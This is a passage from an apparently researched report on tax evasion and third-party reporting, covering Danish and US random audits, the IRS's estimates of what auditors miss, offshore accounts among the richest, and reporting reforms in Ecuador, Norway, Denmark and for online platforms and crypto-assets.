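So tax rates did affect evasion, contrary to the simple model, but not by much. The method counts any evasion that auditors missed as legal avoidance, so the true effect may be larger. Kleven and colleagues point out that a slightly more complicated version of the model, in which penalties rise more than proportionally with the tax evaded, would allow for some effect. They concluded that enforcement reduces evasion much more effectively than lower tax rates, and that authorities should spend more on third-party reporting and less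 on auditing self-reported items.

### Mistakes and honest taxpayers

Kleven and colleagues counted every upward correction as evasion, although some must have been honest mistakes. Danish officials can fine a taxpayer for attempted fraud, but they rarely do, because intent is hard to prove.

Overstated income gives a rough idea of how much understatement was honest error. In the working paper, auditors found that the average taxpayer had understated income by 4,255 kroner and overstated it by 511. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the taxpayer, they would account for about 12% of the understatement, but there is no strong reason to assume this. People forget to declare a fee more easily than they invent one, which would make honest understatement more common. They also forget deductions, which has the opposite effect.

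The Danish tax authority, then called SKAT, put much more weight on mistakes. Its report on how well citizens followed the rules in 2006 (SKAT 2009) gave a very positive picture of both their ability and their willingness to do so. A later fact sheet, SKAT's *Hovedresultater af compliance-undersøgelsen* ("main results of the compliance survey"), put the share of citizens who deliberately tried to get around the rules in 2008 at 0.4%, or 16,000 people. This was about 20,000 fewer than in 2006, which implies about 36,000 that year, or slightly under 1% of citizens. Auditors corrected the returns of a much larger share of people with self-reported income, so by the authority's estimate, most of those people had made mistakes. The few deliberate cheats could still account for much of the missing money.

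The fact sheet credited the good results to digital systems and to the reports that employers and banks send in. Since these reports also prevent mistakes, we can't tell from the low evasion rate on reported income how many people would have cheated without them. SKAT repeated the survey for later years and got similar results. It found that citizens followed the rules about as well in 2010 as in 2008, and better than in 2006. For 2012, it reported a slight further fall in the number of taxpayers who made errors.

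Kleven and colleagues also found that about 70% of taxpayers with positive self-reported income needed no correction, which the simple model cannot explain. Some may have hidden income so well that the auditors missed it, and others may have declared everything because they thought they should. Kleven and colleagues concluded that Danes evade little tax because they are unable to cheat successfully, not because they are unwilling. The evidence for this is good where employers and banks report the income, but much weaker for the people who apparently could have cheated and did not.

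## What audits show in other countries, and what audits miss

The United States also audits a random sample of individual returns, through its National Research Program, and the results resemble Denmark's. In *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, Risler, Fieman and colleagues (2022) estimated that taxpayers misreported about 1% of their wages and about 55% of the income about which payers tell the IRS little or nothing.

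### Misreporting by type of income

| What payers tell the IRS | Main kinds of income | Share misreported | Tax lost per year, as auditors found it | Tax lost per year, including the IRS's estimate of what auditors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, with withholding | Wages, salaries and tips | 1% | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| Substantial reporting, no withholding | Pensions, interest, dividends, taxable Social Security benefits | 6% | $7 billion | $15 billion |
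| Some reporting | Partnership income, capital gains | 15% | $10 billion | $43 billion |
| Little or no reporting | Sole proprietors' profits, rents, farm income | 55% | $50 billion | $126 billion |

Risler and colleagues calculated the share misreported by subtracting overstatements from understatements and dividing by the amounts that taxpayers should have reported, with losses counted as positive. Suppose one shopkeeper makes a profit of $100 and declares $60, while another makes a loss of $100 and claims a loss of $120. Together they misreport $60 out of $200, or 30%. If the loss counted as negative, their combined true income would be zero and the rate could not be calculated. Counting losses as positive also avoids the problem that inflated the Danish rate on self-reported net income.

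The American rates include an estimate of the misreporting that auditors missed, while the Danish rates count only what auditors detected, so the two still aren't directly comparable. For income with little or no third-party reporting, the IRS multiplied the misreporting that auditors found by 2.4. So of every $100 that taxpayers should have declared, they declared $45, auditors found about $23, and the IRS estimates that auditors missed the other $32. Without that estimate, the misreporting rate is roughly $23 out of the $68 that was declared or found, or about a third. For wages, the IRS multiplied by 2.7, so the rate without the correction is well under 1%. The gap between wages and income with little or no reporting is therefore still large without the correction.

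Some of the misreported income in the better-reported categories is also money that payers don't report, such as tips. Because the audits caught too few tips to support a separate estimate, the IRS assumed that people hide them at the rate auditors detected among sole proprietors. The misreporting rate for taxable Social Security benefits is 13%, although the government reports the benefits. The share of the benefits that is taxable rises with a person's other income, so a pensioner who hides rental income will also understate the taxable benefits.

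The American figures mostly compare different people, such as employees and shopkeepers, so they are weaker evidence about motives than the Danish figures, which compare different kinds of income received by the same people. The American figures also include honest mistakes. *Tax Gap* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives audit results for sole proprietors in 2014 and 2015. Auditors found that 65% of them had understated their income, by an average of about $13,500, and 7.5% had overstated it, by an average of about $3,500. Total overstatements were about 3% of total understatements, so mistakes that are equally likely to go either way can't explain much of the missing income.

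GAO has since tried to estimate deliberate fraud. Its *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the annual loss at between $116 billion and $304 billion, or about 2% to 6% of all federal tax owed. The range includes losses from identity theft and dishonest tax preparers, so it isn't simply the deliberate part of the tax gap. According to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*, the head of the IRS objected that GAO's definition of fraud was too broad and included ordinary noncompliance.

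### The latest tax gap

In the most recent official estimate, for tax year 2022, the IRS (2024) projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time, and that late payments and enforcement would reduce this to $606 billion. Understated tax on returns filed on time made up $539 billion of the $696 billion. The $696 billion was $200 billion higher than the average for 2014 to 2016, but the economy had grown by a similar proportion, and the share of tax that people paid on time stayed at about 85%.

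The IRS took this as a sign that taxpayers' behaviour had not changed. But the IRS made the projection largely by applying misreporting rates from the 2014–2016 audits to later incomes, so the projection could not have shown a change in how honestly people fill in their returns.

An update for tax year 2023 was due in the autumn of 2025. *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the IRS still lists it as delayed and that the agency's chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are. Johnson, who wrote the article and set up the research programme now in use at the IRS, argues that the delay will make it harder to see how recent staff cuts and changes in tax law affect compliance. The latest official estimate of the total tax owed was still the one for 2022 when GAO published its fraud estimate in September 2026.

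### Estimating what auditors miss

Auditors can find only income that leaves some trace, such as a bank deposit, an invoice or a payer's report. In 1976 the IRS ran an audit study in which the auditors did not see payers' reports, and afterwards it compared their findings with those reports. The auditors found only about 30% of the undeclared income shown in the reports, missing $2.28 for every dollar they found.

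After this study, the IRS began multiplying the undeclared income that auditors found without the help of payers' reports, usually by 3.28. If an auditor found $1,000 of undeclared cash, the IRS assumed the true amount was $3,280. But the 1976 comparison covered only income that payers had reported, and a cash job that no one has written down may be much harder to find than forgotten bank interest. A single multiplier also ignores differences between taxpayers.

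In the late 1980s, the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method called detection controlled estimation, which relies on differences between auditors. Each auditor detects only a share of the income a taxpayer didn't declare, and that share varies from auditor to auditor. Suppose two auditors examine similar groups of restaurants, and one finds an average of $5,000 in undeclared income per return while the other finds $10,000. If the restaurants are alike, the first auditor must be missing at least half of the undeclared income. The IRS uses this method to estimate what it would have found if every auditor had been as good as the best.

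In the full method, a statistical model estimates for each item how likely a taxpayer is to misreport it, how much the taxpayer then leaves out, and how much of this each auditor detects. To distinguish between auditors, the IRS generally needs each of them to have examined at least 15 returns with that item. The model then estimates the probability that each return contains income the auditor missed. The IRS draws a random number for each return and adds missing income if the number is no higher than that probability. It repeats the draw ten times, calculates the tax each time, and averages the results.

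Feinstein's method gave about as much undetected income for the old audits as the 1976 multiplier did. For 2014 to 2016, it raised the estimated loss from understated individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the official figure is tax that no auditor found. The correction varied by type of income, multiplying the estimated tax lost on sole proprietors' profits by 2.3 and the estimated tax lost on partnership and similar income by 4.2.

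IRS officials told GAO that they do not know whether the correction is too high or too low. It will be too low if even the best auditors miss some kinds of evasion. For example, comparing auditors cannot reveal Swiss bank accounts that none of them ever finds. The correction will be too high if some auditors find more because they wrongly treat legitimate items as evasion, since their colleagues are then counted as having missed the same thing. McDermott adds that the IRS does not remove findings that supervisors or appeals later reverse, so the correction can enlarge these errors too.

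The IRS has little means of checking its correction for what auditors miss. It cannot audit the same taxpayer twice to see whether a second auditor finds more, and it publishes no margin of error for the tax gap. It has also cut the annual sample from about 14,000 returns to about 4,000, which leaves fewer auditors with enough cases to compare. In one pilot, IRS specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the auditors who normally handle the random sample both looked at returns with incomes above $30 million. The specialists generally picked out different problems than the regular auditors did. If the regular auditors never find those problems, the correction will not include them.

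### Low detected evasion among the richest

In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) pooled random audits of 105,167 taxpayers for tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 in the top 1%. They counted honest mistakes as evasion. Before any correction, auditors found that taxpayers had left out 4.0% of their true income. The rate was between 4% and 5% for most of the income distribution, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01%.

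This is surprising, because payers report a much smaller share of top earners' income. Wages and pensions make up about 90% of income in the bottom 99%. In the top 0.01%, about two-thirds of income comes from private businesses, capital gains and miscellaneous sources. If the misreporting rate for each kind of income were the same for everyone, the very rich would evade more than other people.

A detected rate of 0.6% could mean that the very rich are unusually honest, evading only 0.6% of their income, and that auditors find everything. It could equally mean that they evade 12% and auditors find one-twentieth of it. Auditing more people in the same way would measure the 0.6% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The same difficulty arises in testing AI models. Telling the two explanations apart requires a source of information that doesn't miss the same things as audits,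 and Guyton and colleagues used several.

The IRS's ordinary audits target returns that look suspicious. Between 2007 and 2013, the IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone it didn't audit paid all the tax they owed, this group evaded at least 1.2% of its tax. Random audits had implied less than 0.05%.

Few people in the random sample have incomes this high, and Guyton and colleagues accept that the difference may not be statistically significant. But the 1.2% is calculated as if nobody outside the audited 17% evaded anything. If these audits caught only half of the group's evasion, the true rate would be about 2.4%, and Guyton and colleagues say the random audits are precise enough to show that they measured a lower rate than that.

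#### Offshore accounts

In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on undeclared foreign bank accounts. It took legal action against foreign banks, and some of them handed over customer records. It also offered account holders a way to come forward without criminal prosecution. Guyton and colleagues found the tax returns of 50,020 people who used this offer. They also identified 31,752 people who first declared an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. These accounts held $124 billion, about half of which belonged to the top 0.1% of earners.

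The IRS had randomly audited some of these people before they came forward. Auditors in the random programme did not specifically check foreign accounts before tax year 2009. After they began to, they examined 41 people who later appeared on the list of haven account holders, and flagged fewer than five of them for a problem with foreign accounts. Of the people who first declared a foreign account between 2009 and 2011, in a tax haven or elsewhere, 187 had already been randomly audited, and again auditors had noticed a problem in fewer than five cases.

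These samples are small and biased towards cases where audits failed, because anyone an audit had caught would no longer have had a secret account to disclose. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole random sample. Auditors found undeclared foreign accounts in only a tiny share of it, even among the highest earners. Yet nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appear on the lists of people who later disclosed an account, and those lists include only some of the people who had one. A few may not have known they had to declare a legitimate account, but Guyton and colleagues think this is unlikely for very rich people with money in tax havens.

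#### Private businesses

American partnerships and S corporations, a common type of private company, generally pay no income tax. Instead, their owners declare the profits on their personal returns. When auditors examined an owner in the random sample, they usually did not check whether the business had reported its own income correctly. As a result, up to half of the income at the very top received no thorough examination.

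Auditors found that sole proprietors had left out 37% of their income, but that partners and S corporation owners had left out only 5%. Payers report relatively little about either kind of business, but the auditors examined business accounts only for the sole proprietors. In a smaller programme, the IRS audited a random selection of S corporations themselves and found that they had understated their net income by about 20%. Much of the owners' apparent honesty was therefore due to auditors not examining the companies' accounts.

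An S corporation or partnership sends the IRS a statement of each owner's share of the profit. But an owner who controls the business also controls the statement, so it offers little of the protection that an employer's report does. The problem is the same as collusion in a very small firm, except that here the payer and the taxpayer are the same person.

#### Why hiding pays more at the top

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by adding a fixed cost of concealment to Allingham and Sandmo's model. A taxpayer can pay for something like a shell company, which makes evasion harder to detect. Let C be its cost and T the evaded tax, with θ again the penalty as a share of that tax. If concealment lowers the chance of detection from p₀ to p₁, it is worth buying when

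(p₀ − p₁)(1 + θ)T > C

Suppose a way of hiding income costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of detection from 20% to 2%, and that the penalty is half of the evaded tax, on top of the tax itself. It is then worth buying only for someone evading more than about $185,000 in tax. At a 40% rate, that means hiding about $463,000 of income, which few ordinary households could do. The rich also have more to gain from lowering their chance of detection because the IRS audits them more often. In this model, audits would detect little evasion at the top if the rich evade a great deal and hide it well.

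### Leaked bank records in Scandinavia

Leaked bank records can show evasion that tax authorities fail to find and account holders do not confess. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) matched leaked customer lists from offshore financial institutions, including HSBC's Swiss private bank, to official wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Offshore accounts were heavily concentrated among the richest households. The paper estimated that the wealthiest 0.01% of households evaded about 25% of the tax they owed, whereas random audits detected less than 5% at every level of wealth.

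The researchers inferred indirectly that 25% of the tax was missing. They used the leaks to see how hidden wealth was divided among households at particular institutions, then applied this division to a separate estimate of all the wealth that Scandinavians held offshore. The result depends on that total, which nobody can observe directly, and on whether the customers in the leaks were typical of people with offshore accounts. The concentration of hidden wealth among the richest households is better established than the exact evasion rate. It also suggests that the low overall evasion rate in the Danish experiment is a poor guide to evasion by the few richest Danes.

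These studies don't contradict the finding that people rarely hide income that payers report. In the years they cover, foreign banks generally did not report to the account holder's tax authority, so reporting income from a secret Swiss account was left to the account holder, and that income was especially well hidden.

### Criticism of the estimates for the very rich

Economists disagree about how to interpret the random audits. DeBacker and colleagues analysed similar American audit data in 2020 and also found little evasion among the highest earners. Guyton and colleagues found similar figures but argue that the low rate reflects poor detection rather than greater honesty. The offshore disclosures are good evidence for their view, because they revealed that auditors had examined people with undeclared accounts and found nothing.

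The amount missing remains much less certain. Guyton and colleagues added estimates of offshore and business evasion to the audit results under cautious, middling and high assumptions, which raised total unreported income by 11% to 29%. The share belonging to the top 1% of earners, which was 11.4% in the audits alone, rose by 9 to 33 percentage points. They say they do not have enough data to settle on a figure within this range. Adding the IRS's correction for undetected income makes the distribution even more uncertain.

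Appeals could reverse these findings too, since the $967 million consists of recommendations auditors made before any dispute. Rich taxpayers can afford to contest them, and some of their tax arrangements are hard to classify as either avoidance or evasion. Guyton and colleagues follow the auditors' judgment in these cases and acknowledge that this adds uncertainty. Appeals are less of a problem for the evidence from offshore accounts, because it comes mainly from people who disclosed the accounts themselves.

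In an earlier version of their paper, Reck, Guyton and colleagues concluded that random audits underestimate evasion at the top. In the 2025 version, Guyton and colleagues limit this conclusion to the procedures the IRS used for tax years 2006 to 2013, and say that random audits need not have these weaknesses. An authority could choose taxpayers at random and also examine their companies and foreign accounts, although this would cost more.

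Around 2007, private businesses may have accounted for about twice as much lost tax as offshore accounts, but the balance has probably changed since then. Governments have pursued offshore evasion much harder, and many foreign banks now report their customers' accounts. Over the same period, American private businesses of this kind have earned a growing share of income, while the IRS has audited far fewer of them.

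## What happens when reporting is extended to new kinds of income

Audits find little evasion on wages and a lot on small-business profits, but wages and profits also differ in ways besides who reports them. To isolate the effect of reporting, economists look for cases where a government began to check something that people had previously declared on their own word, and follow the same taxpayers before and after the change. Because governments rarely introduce such checks at random, the studies also need a comparison group that the change did not affect.

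### Dependents and gifts to charity

American taxpayers used to get a tax exemption for each dependent, usually a child, and the IRS had little way to check that the child existed. From tax year 1987, it required a Social Security number for most dependents. The number lets a computer check that the child is real and that nobody else has claimed the same one, although it is not a report from a payer. Slemrod, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?*, cite a 1991 count showing 7 million fewer claims after the change and describe most of the missing claims as fraudulent.

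The only comparison is with earlier years, which is less of a problem than usual because the number of children in a country does not suddenly fall by millions. It is harder to tell how many of the claims were lies, since separated parents might each have claimed the same child in good faith, and some parents may not have obtained a number in time. The count also does not show whether people who lost a false dependent made up for it elsewhere on the return.

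Denmark extended reporting to a deduction in 2008, with the opposite effect on revenue. Charities began reporting the gifts they received, and the tax authority filled in the deduction, which donors had previously had to enter themselves. Gillitzer and Skov (2018), in *The use of third-party information reporting for tax deductions*, found that the number of deductions doubled and their total value rose by 15%. One might have expected a fall, since few people face an audit and many of the old deductions could have been false.

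The new deductions were small. Suppose 100 donors each claimed 1,000 kroner before the reform and kept doing so afterward. If the number of claims doubled and the total rose by 15%, the 100 new claimants claimed an average of 150 kroner each.

Gillitzer and Skov attribute the increase to donors who had not been claiming deductions they were entitled to. In the working-paper version, *Evidence on unclaimed charitable contributions from the Introduction of third-part information reporting*, they report that giving did not change around the time of the reform and that an earlier random audit had found hardly any exaggerated gifts. Reporting and pre-filling began together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Pre-filling probably mattered more, because a reminder helps donors who have forgotten a gift more than the threat of being caught does.

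The earlier random audit had not detected the unclaimed deductions either. This weakens the Danish audit experiment's rough measure of honest error, which compared overstated with understated income. If auditors tend to miss errors that cost the taxpayer money, honest mistakes are more common than that measure indicates.

### Card payments to American small businesses

In 2011 the United States extended third-party reporting to some of the receipts of sole proprietors, whose income its audits had found to be the least accurately declared. Companies that process card payments, and payment networks such as PayPal, began sending the IRS and each business a Form 1099-K showing how much the business had received through them. The form does not cover cash sales or the expenses a business deducts to calculate its profit.

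A form of this kind can expose only evaders who declare less than the amount it reports. Suppose a café receives $80,000 by card and $40,000 in cash. If its owner used to declare $60,000, the form shows that this is too low, and the owner will probably raise the figure to at least $80,000. But if the owner used to declare $90,000 and hide $30,000 of the cash, the form doesn't reveal the missing income. Even before 2011, card sales left a trail, so people who wanted to hide income had good reason to hide cash first.

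This may be why the overall effect was small. Slemrod and colleagues examined the returns of all American sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012 and found no sudden rise in total declared profits when the form was introduced. They then looked for the businesses that the form should have affected most, which were those that had been declaring very little and took most of their money by card. Under the model, these businesses should declare receipts close to the amount on the form. About 10% of the businesses that received the form declared receipts within 5% of that amount.

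For comparison, Slemrod and colleagues used businesses whose card receipts came to less than half of what they declared, since the form gave those businesses little reason to react. The two groups had been growing at different speeds before 2011, so the researchers measured how far each departed from its own earlier trend. They estimated that:

- up to 30% of the taxpayers in the affected group filed a return for their business because of the form
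- those who had already been filing raised their declared receipts by up to 24%
- those who had already been filing also raised their declared expenses, by up to 13%

Much of the increase in expenses was on the "Other Expenses" line. Taxpayers filing for a business for the first time were also much more likely than others to declare expenses exactly equal to their receipts, which leaves no profit to tax.

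Slemrod and colleagues conclude that higher expenses largely cancelled the added receipts, but the percentages alone do not establish this. A profitable business has lower expenses than receipts, so a 13% rise in expenses would cancel at most a little over half of a 24% rise in receipts. However, both figures are upper estimates, and both are averages of growth rates that count small and large businesses equally, so they can't be converted into dollars.

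A more serious doubt is that Slemrod and colleagues chose the affected group by what businesses declared after the form arrived, which the form itself may have changed. An honest shop that sells only online will also declare receipts close to its card total, because all its customers pay electronically. The researchers found signs that the group included such businesses as well as others that probably also took cash. When they repeated the calculation for years before the form existed, they found only small effects, which suggests that the method does not produce large false ones. But they had no audit results, so they could not tell which of the added expenses were genuine.

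### Revenue notices in Ecuador

Ecuador provides clearer evidence of displacement, because researchers there could compare a firm's return for the same year before and after it learned that the tax authority had information about it. A firm that wants to deduct its purchases must list its suppliers and the amount it paid each one. The authority can estimate a supplier's sales by adding up what its customers report paying it, and can supplement this total with card, customs and bank records. The estimate is usually too low because it leaves out most cash sales to consumers.

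Until 2011 the authority hardly used this information. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that 24% of company returns for 2009 and 2010 declared less revenue than other parties had reported. In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms with such discrepancies to correct their old returns. In the notices about 2008 it said only that the declared revenue was too low, but in those about 2009 and 2010 it also gave its own figure.

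| Tax year | Notices sent | Did the notice state the authority's figure? | Firms that filed a new return | Of these, firms that matched the authority's figure exactly | Revenue added per dollar of discrepancy, among firms that added any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,136 | No | 19% | 6% | 36 cents |
| 2009 | 2,221 | Yes | 11% | 39% | 92 cents |
| 2010 | 2,636 | Yes | 16% | 35% | 93 cents |

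Most firms did not respond. Some never received the email, since about 7% of the addresses were invalid and others were probably out of date. Ignoring a notice was also fairly safe, because under Ecuadorian law the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to correct its return only if an official had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive to do for thousands of firms. The model in which the detection probability jumps close to 1 assumes that detection leads to payment, but in Ecuador the authority could detect a discrepancy and still collect nothing.

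Firms that responded seem to have declared as little as they could. Those that knew the authority's figure generally raised their declared revenue only to that figure, even when this meant adding hundreds of thousands of dollars. Firms that had to guess the figure added much less, which implies they were still leaving out revenue the authority already knew about.

For every extra dollar of revenue that firms reported, they also reported 96 cents more in costs, so their taxable profit hardly changed. Carrillo and colleagues explain this with a model in which the tax authority chooses firms to audit partly by their profit as a share of revenue. A firm therefore wants to look small and reasonably profitable, and may leave out some of its real costs along with its revenue.

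Suppose a firm has revenue of 150 and costs of 130, so its true profit is 20. It declares revenue of 100 and costs of 90, for a profit of 10. After the notice, it raises its declared revenue by 50 to the true figure and, in line with the average, its declared costs by 48 to 138. Its declared profit is now 12. Of the 48 in added costs, 40 are genuine costs that it had left out before and 8 are false. The false costs hide 8 of its profit, compared with the 10 it hid before by understating revenue.

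Nobody knows what share of the added costs was genuine. Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of returns declared lower costs than other parties had reported, so some of the added costs were probably genuine. They think at least some were fake, and they give reasons to doubt that firms were merely correcting careless returns. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue. If a firm had forgotten part of its business, the forgotten part should have been about as profitable as the rest, but the two profit rates were unrelated. Firms also favoured costs that are hard to verify, and they increased "Other Administrative Costs" most often.

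Almost none of the comparison firms, which received no notice, changed their old returns, and on average their declared revenue and costs did not change significantly. Because every transaction had taken place years earlier, the notified firms could not have been responding by selling or buying less. The main limitation is that the authority picked firms with large discrepancies, so the results may not apply to Ecuadorian firms in general.

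The loss from non-response and the loss from added costs can be combined. If a share r of firms respond, if they declare a share m of the discrepancy, and if they cancel a share d of what they declare, then each dollar of discovered revenue adds

r × m × (1 − d)

dollars of taxable profit. In the 2009 and 2010 rounds, about 12% of the notified firms added revenue, so the result is roughly 0.12 × 0.93 × 0.04, or less than half a cent. This assumes that the firms that responded had discrepancies of average size, which is close to the truth. If every firm had responded and added costs in the same way, the gain would have been about 4 cents. If only 12% had responded but none had added costs, it would have been about 11 cents. The added costs therefore did more damage than the silence of most firms.

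The notices raised about $2 million in total. The two rounds covering 2009 and 2010 would have raised $193 million if every notified firm had accepted the authority's figure and left its reported costs unchanged.

### Automatic reports from foreign banks

The owner of a bank account has no expenses to inflate, but can move the money. In 2017 and 2018, more than 100 countries and territories, including all the large offshore financial centres, began to exchange bank data automatically under the Common Reporting Standard. For example, a bank in Switzerland with a Danish customer reports the account to the Swiss authorities, which pass the information to Denmark.

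In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) matched the reports about Danish residents to their tax returns, wealth records and international bank transfers. They estimated what happened to the financial wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden abroad:

- Danes brought about 40% of it home.
- They left about 20% abroad but began to declare it.
- About 10% was still undeclared, but the tax authority could now see it and could collect the tax by auditing the owners.
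- The authority still did not capture the remaining 30%.

Boas and colleagues add up the first three groups and conclude that the tax lost through offshore accounts fell by about 70%. Without the audits, the figure would be 60%.

To measure the money brought home, researchers compared transfers from Danes' own accounts abroad with payments that Danes received from other people, because a general rise in business with tax havens should have affected both. The transfers from people's own accounts rose. When the money reached Denmark, the owners' declared wealth rose by the same amount, so the money had not been declared before. Most of it belonged to the richest 0.1% of households, already known from offshore leaks to be the main owners of hidden wealth. These households also paid more tax in later years.

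The number of people who declared financial income from abroad tripled, but most of the new accounts were small. Many account holders did not declare the income at first, but more did so after the tax authority wrote to those it knew had foreign assets.

These percentages depend on an estimate of how much wealth would have stayed hidden if nothing had changed, which nobody can observe directly. The abrupt change in behaviour when the new rules arrived is easier to verify. Later research on France, South Africa and Colombia has also found large improvements in compliance.

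#### Why foreign reports work less well than domestic ones

If 30% of the hidden wealth still escapes, evasion on foreign accounts is roughly ten times as common as on domestic income that payers report. Denmark does not enter foreign banks' figures on pre-filled returns, partly because they aren't reliable enough. When Boas and colleagues had a random sample of discrepancies audited, some were the bank's errors, and in others the taxpayer had declared the income in the wrong box. The correct tax rate can also depend on the country the income comes from. An official therefore has to look at each case, and taxpayers know that officials have time for only some of them.

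The researchers looked at Danes who had transferred money to or from their own accounts abroad. The foreign banks should have reported all of these people to Denmark, but in close to 30% of cases Denmark received no report. Danish tax officials can audit a bank in Copenhagen but not one in Singapore, and Singapore gains no revenue by making its banks report accurately to Denmark.

Owners can also move their wealth into assets that the agreement does not cover, since it applies only to bank deposits, shares, bonds, funds and some insurance contracts. An investor who sells foreign shares and buys a flat in London no longer has a financial account for a bank to report, although the rent is still taxable in many countries. The Danish estimates give a rough upper limit on how much wealth could have moved this way. If Danes brought home, declared or exposed 70% of what would have stayed hidden,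 then foreign property, non-reporting banks and all other hiding places together hold at most the other 30%. This limit could be wrong if the estimate of the original amount is wrong, and the share that moved into property could be different in countries whose residents buy more property abroad.

### Employers and workers who agree to hide wages

All these changes relied on the third party to report accurately. Large firms find it hard to hide wages because too many employees know the true figures, but a hairdresser with two assistants can hide them more easily. Norwegian firms had a considerable incentive to do so in 2014, when the combined tax on an additional krone of wages could reach 47.2%, compared with 27% on profits. Even a firm that declared all its sales, and so paid extra profit tax on the wages it concealed, could save about 20 kroner for every 100 kroner of undeclared wages and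 share the saving with the worker.

From 2014, Norway required restaurants, hairdressers, beauty salons, and car repair and car care businesses to keep a daily list of everyone working on the premises. Inspectors could arrive without warning and compare the list with the people they found. Without a list, an employer could claim that an undeclared worker had started that morning. When Danish inspectors visited businesses in 2004, a third of the unregistered workers they met said it was their first day.

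Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle (2018), in *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees*, worked with the tax authority in Oslo to test the inspections. They randomly assigned 923 of 2,462 firms to be inspected. The authority wanted to visit suspicious firms more often, so it sorted the firms into 12 groups by trade, size and risk, and randomly chose firms from each group at different rates. The researchers compared what the firms reported for 2012, before the inspections, with what they reported for 2014. They left out the largest 10% of firms, where collusion was least likely.

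Firms assigned to an inspection reported 18% more wages than the comparison firms, about 100,000 kroner more per firm, and 22% more employees. Before the inspections, the two groups had reported nearly the same amounts. The larger rise in employees suggests that many firms had been hiding entire workers, not just paying registered staff extra in cash. It also makes it unlikely that the inspections simply led employers to raise very low wages.

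The 18% is the effect of being assigned an inspection, but inspectors visited only about half of the assigned firms. Some of the others had closed, moved away or turned out not to need a staff list. The effect on the firms that were visited must therefore have been larger. Bjørneby and colleagues estimate that these firms reported 77% more wages, but the estimate is so imprecise that chance could plausibly explain it. Even the estimate of 100,000 kroner has a plausible range from almost nothing to about 200,000.

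The effect declined steadily with firm size, as the theory of collusion predicts. But the differences between the size groups were not statistically significant, so the pattern is only suggestive.

In the Danish experiment, audits had no measurable effect on the wages people declared the following year. This does not show that all the evasion had been found, because the auditors worked mainly from documents, which rarely reveal a false figure that an employer and a worker have agreed on. The Norwegian inspectors did not have to rely on what the two parties had written, since they could count the people in the room. The very low evasion rate on Danish wages therefore leaves out most undeclared work in small firms.

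### Online platforms and crypto-assets

Governments are now extending third-party reporting to income earned through online platforms and to crypto-assets. The United States tightened its rules for platforms and then loosened them. Card companies must report payments of any size on Form 1099-K, but payment networks must report only if a business receives more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions. In 2021 Congress lowered this threshold to $600, whatever the number of transactions. The IRS repeatedly delayed the change, and in July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored the old threshold before the new one had fully taken effect. The same act raised the threshold for reporting payments to independent contractors from $600 to $2,000, starting with payments made in 2026.

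Such thresholds leave out many people with small earnings. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes how several large platforms stopped reporting their workers as contractors, for whom the threshold was then $600, and began treating themselves as payment networks. Most of the large platforms still sent forms to all their workers until 2016, but from 2017 some sent them only to workers who were paid more than $20,000. Garin and colleagues compared the national trend with the trend in Massachusetts and Vermont, which had their own $600 thresholds, and estimated that nearly a million platform workers a year had dropped out of federal reporting. They did not measure how many of these workers then stopped declaring the income.

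Even when a platform reports a worker's income to the IRS, the worker may not declare it. The number of platform workers reported to the IRS tripled between 2019 and 2023, to about 5.6 million, mostly because delivery work grew. Yet the number of people who declared self-employment income and had a matching form stayed the same. This is partly because other kinds of freelance work declined by more than 11%, and workers with high expenses may have had no profit to declare. Still, Garin and colleagues find that much of the growth in platform work does not appear in self-employment tax filings.

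The European Union has required platforms since 2023 to report what they pay to sellers, drivers and people who let out their homes, and since January 2026 it has required crypto-asset companies to collect similar information about their customers' transactions. Denmark had already ordered domestic crypto exchanges in 2019 to hand over records of their customers' transactions. American brokers that hold customers' crypto-assets must report sales made from 2025 onwards, but in April 2025 Congress cancelled a rule that would have extended this duty to decentralized exchanges, where customers trade without handing their assets to a company. Crypto-assets are easy to move, so a customer who wants to avoid such a report can switch to a foreign exchange or hold the assets privately.

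### When wider reporting reduces total evasion

The best evidence for displacement comes from business profits, because profit is revenue minus costs and a firm can lower it on paper by misreporting either one. A tax authority that receives reports about revenue but not costs can check only half of the calculation. Reports about costs only partly solve the problem, because they establish the minimum a firm spent and the authority needs to know the maximum. Unless the reports cover nearly every cost, an official still has to visit the firm to find out whether an extra $50,000 of consultancy fees is real, and the reports were meant to make such visits unnecessary.

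Carrillo and colleagues suggest letting firms deduct only costs that are easy to verify. A government could also tax revenue instead of profit, so that firms could not lower their tax by inflating their costs. But a revenue tax falls harder on firms with low profit margins. A tax of 1% on revenue would take half the profit of a grocer who makes 2 cents on each dollar of sales, but only a fiftieth of the profit of a consultant who makes 50 cents. Some governments with weak tax authorities may reasonably accept this unfairness, since a fairer tax that firms can easily evade may bring in very little.

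Displacement is less of a risk when a taxpayer has little else to adjust. Third parties report almost everything on the return of a Danish employee with a salary, a mortgage and a union membership, so an invented deduction would stand out. A café owner who can no longer hide card sales can still underreport cash sales or inflate dozens of kinds of expense. The same new reporting requirement can therefore raise a lot of tax from one taxpayer and hardly any from another.

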